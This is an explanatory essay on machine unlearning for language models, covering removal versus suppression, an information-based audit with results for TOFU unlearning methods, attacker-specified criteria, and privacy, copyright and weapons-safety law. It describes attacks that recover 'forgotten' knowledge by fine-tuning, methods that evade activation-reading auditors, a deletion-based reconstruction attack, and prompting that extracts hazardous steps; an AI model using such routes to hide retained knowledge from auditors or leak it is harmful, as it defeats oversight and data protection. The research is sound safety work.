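Editing the training data only partly determines what a finished model will produce. Cooper and colleagues trace much of the confusion about unlearning to people who ask for either removal or output suppression and expect the other to follow. Two of the five mismatches they describe between methods and expectations are that neither guarantees the other. Suppressed information may remain in the parameters and appear in response to an unusual prompt. A model can also reproduce removed information by generalising. For example, a model trained without a certain telephone number can still learn the format of telephone numbers and might produce that one.

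A third mismatch is that researchers mostly test a model's outputs, which aren't the same as the model itself. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of similar patients. A user then supplies the patient's age and address, and the model combines these with what it learned about the others to infer and disclose the patient's state of health, even though the records were removed perfectly. The remaining mismatches are that controlling outputs doesn't control what people do with them, and that both removal and suppression can unintentionally damage other knowledge.

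Removal and suppression can conflict. A filter that stops a chatbot from naming the chemist's birthplace has to contain the birthplace. A filter for pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise him, so the system as a whole still holds information about what he looks like. Facebook had this problem when it tried to stop users from posting intimate images of people who hadn't consented. It asked the people in the images to upload them so that its software could recognise copies. A filter doesn't help someone who objects to a company holding the information at all.

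The 2025 survey *SoK*, by Jie Ren and colleagues, applies the same division to methods, based on what their designers intended. It calls gradient ascent, NPO and subtracting parameter changes "removal-intended". It calls refusal training, RMU and filters "suppression-intended", because their designers accept that the model may still encode the data. The survey suggests that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge.

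Classifying methods by intention helps readers understand what a paper claims, but intention can't be a criterion of success. The survey discusses evidence that many methods intended for removal behave like suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify methods by their guarantees instead, and put gradient ascent and NPO under suppression from the start. Determining which classification is right for a particular model requires measuring what is left in it.

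### How much information is left?

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, propose such a measure. (This is a different Goel from the one who studied partly known backdoors.) They take a yes-or-no question, $Y$, about each text: did it belong to the forget set? They record the activations of the original model, $B$, and of the unlearned model, $U$, as each reads the text. The information that the original model's activations carry about $Y$ then splits into two parts:

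$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}$$

The part found only in the original model, $I_{\text{uniq}}$, is "unlearned knowledge". The part both models share, $I_\cap$, is "residual knowledge", and successful unlearning should bring it close to zero.

The shared part can be estimated by training two simple classifiers to predict $Y$, one from each model's activations, while pushing them to give the same predictions. If half of the texts come from the forget set, the uncertainty about $Y$ starts at one bit. If the best such pair of classifiers still leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty, the residual knowledge is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 bits.

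These are their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors:

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
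| Retrained model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The retrained model scored almost zero, which is good evidence that the measure detects the effect of training on the authors and not just that the texts are about different people. The methods ranked in the same order on models from two other families. Residual knowledge also predicted how well two attacks could undo the unlearning, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference score.

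The exact values are less reliable. All five methods started from the same original model, so under the formula above, the two kinds of knowledge should add up to the same total in every row. But the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU. Some of the estimates must therefore be off by amounts comparable to many of the differences between methods.

The measure also gives only a lower limit on how much information remains. Goel and colleagues present this as a strength in an audit, because a high score shows that information remains. But a low score may only mean that simple classifiers couldn't find it. Their suggestion that a score near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning therefore goes too far, although they acknowledge elsewhere that they can't give certified guarantees.

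RMU left the least residual knowledge of the five methods when classifiers read the model's activations, although the *SoK* survey classes it as suppression. But RMU failed Deeb and Roger's relearning test on random birthdays, while gradient ascent passed. This is probably because RMU scrambles the activations that the classifiers read, and a little further training unscrambles them. RMU therefore seems to protect against an auditor who reads activations, but not against an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

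The choice of $Y$ also affects what the method measures. Here $Y$ is membership of the forget set, whereas in Deeb and Roger's definition it is the answer to a question. A model retrained on the other 39 documents about the chemist should carry almost no information about whether the old website was in the training data, but plenty about the chemist's birthplace, Trieste. If a developer made $Y$ the birthplace instead, the same method would measure progress towards concept removal. Goel and colleagues leave the study of specific sensitive facts to later work.

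They also turn the measure into a safeguard. If the two classifiers give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that a question concerns the forget set, its risk score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)\,(1 - |p_1 - p_2|)$$

and the system declines to answer when the score is high. A question about one supposedly forgotten author had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85, which gives a score of 0.82. For another author they were 0.95 and 0.17, so the unlearned model no longer reacted much, and the score was 0.12. Declining risky questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But $p_1$ comes from the original model's activations, so the developer would have to keep that model running, with the deleted data's influence intact. This may be acceptable for a safety filter. It is a strange way to honour a deletion request.

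### Naming the attacker

A definition based on resistance to recovery needs to state who is trying to recover the information, how, and for how long. The 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues writes this into the criterion itself. An intervention passes if

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta, \qquad D_h \le \kappa$$

for every route $p$ by which the information could come out, every attack $a$ and every time $h$ after the intervention. $V$ is the influence that remains, $Q$ is how useful the system still is, and $D$ is how much it has changed in ways nobody asked for. The developer has to set the three limits before judging the result.

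For the chemist's birthplace, the developer might test three routes (the chatbot's own answers, its search index and an agent's notes), three attacks (plain questions, role-play prompts and a thousand steps of fine-tuning) and two times (the same day and six months later). That makes $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ measurements of $V$, all of which must stay below the limit. If the developer skips one, the claim is unsupported, even if the other 17 are below the limit.

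This criterion doesn't require a comparison with a retrained model, so it can cover facts, skills and agents' notes that were never in the training data. But whoever writes the list of questions and attacks decides how demanding the test is. A developer who lists only plain questions will pass easily, and the list will leave out any attack that nobody thought of. A developer judging its own model also has an obvious interest in keeping the list short.

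### Privacy

If the chemist objects that a company used the website without consent, record removal addresses the complaint, and retraining equivalence is the right standard. According to Cooper and colleagues, output suppression might then be irrelevant, and it might even be acceptable for the model to infer things about the chemist, provided that everyone whose data it uses to do so has consented.

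The developer must still decide which records the request covers. Someone who wants their photographs removed from an image generator's training data might mean only portraits, or also family pictures with other people in them, or street scenes with them in the background. A developer that retrains once a year also couldn't rely on its next run to meet the deadline in California's privacy law, which gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90.

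European law already has an example of output suppression for complaints about exposure. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that when Google has to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name, it must do so on the versions of its search engine for EU member states, but not on all versions worldwide. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage.

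The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant risk that somebody could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. This definition is based on how well a model resists data recovery, and it specifies which attackers count. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to delete some or all of the dataset, or the model itself. Guidance that the French regulator, the CNIL, published in 2025 is milder in practice, since it accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate.

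A model that has perfectly unlearned the old website but still answers "Trieste" would probably fail the Board's test for anonymity, because a simple question can extract the chemist's personal data. Data protection law would then apply to the model, but the developer would not necessarily have to remove the birthplace, because the exceptions to Article 17, such as freedom of expression, would apply too. Retraining equivalence doesn't provide a way to weigh the right to erasure against those exceptions.

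Matching a retrained model can also harm people who never asked for their data to be deleted. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, prove that for some tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions and watching the results. Suppose a website publishes the median salary of its members, three of whom earn 31, 44 and 52 thousand euros. An attacker has added two fake members who earn nothing, so the published median is 31. When the attacker deletes one fake record, the site correctly recalculates the median as 37.5. This is halfway between 31 and the next salary, so the attacker can work out that the next salary is 44. The attacker now knows the salaries of two members who haven't deleted anything.

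Cohen and colleagues find that existing definitions either permit attacks in which a deletion reveals information about other people, or are too strict to allow even an exact sum. They propose a definition that limits what a deletion may reveal about everyone else, and show that it still permits sums and statistical learning. It protects the people whose data remains, but doesn't specify what the model should forget about the person whose data is deleted.

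### Copyright

For copyright, much depends on whether a model's parameters contain a copy of the work. Two courts ruled differently on this within a week in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model doesn't store or reproduce them. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that both the parameters and the outputs of OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made the models output the lyrics of nine well-known German songs.

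The courts applied different laws to different evidence. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and the generator's outputs, while GEMA's case rested on lyrics that the model reproduced nearly word for word. Neither ruling was final when issued, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the copy.

The choice of definition depends on whether the model's parameters contain a copy of the text. If they do, filtering the outputs leaves the copy in place, so the developer needs to remove the wording from the model. Even perfect record removal may fall short, since the models that Liu and colleagues retrained without any exact copies of the passages could still complete up to 40% of them. The better test is whether anyone can still extract the text by prompting or further training. If the parameters contain no copy, the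 developer only needs to control the outputs, and suppression may be enough.

Suppression has to cover more than exact wording. Cooper and colleagues explain that in US law a picture can infringe copyright if it is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and no formula decides when it is. A method that stops a generator from imitating one drawing of Mickey Mouse may not stop it from imitating another, and a broader method may also block lawful parodies or other cartoon mice. Removal has the same difficulty. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

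A retrained model is weak evidence in court of what caused an output. Suppose an artist complains that a generator's picture resembles a painting, and the developer retrains the model without the painting, gets a similar picture, and argues that the painting wasn't the cause. Cooper and colleagues reject this reasoning because other copies or imitations of the painting may still be in the training data. If the picture changes instead, the artist could argue that the painting was the cause, but this is also weak because two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures. A range of retrained models like Cho's could help the artist show that the change was larger than the usual variation, but it wouldn't solve the problem of copies or imitations left in the training data.

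### Safety

For weapons, the goal is a model that gives no significant help to someone trying to build one, wherever its knowledge came from, and retraining equivalence can't express that goal. The *SoK* survey suggests that suppression may be enough, which is plausible for a chatbot whose parameters stay on the developer's computers. If anyone can download and fine-tune the model, the criterion must also count further training as an attack. Filtering a whole domain out of the training data has so far resisted further training best, though not indefinitely.

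Whichever method the developer uses, someone has to decide what counts as hazardous. Cooper and colleagues note that a pupil could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from a school chemistry course, and that removing school chemistry would probably go too far. Using a test like WMDP avoids this decision because the test is a fixed list of multiple-choice questions. Such tests also don't measure what a model could do for a user who supplies part of the knowledge in the prompt.

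That user may need very little help. Cooper and colleagues imagine somebody who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model to explain the steps they don't understand, or to describe one ordinary reaction. Each answer would be harmless if a student had asked. Refusing such questions would make the model less useful for teaching, but answering them could supply the missing step, even if the model passed every test of hazardous knowledge.
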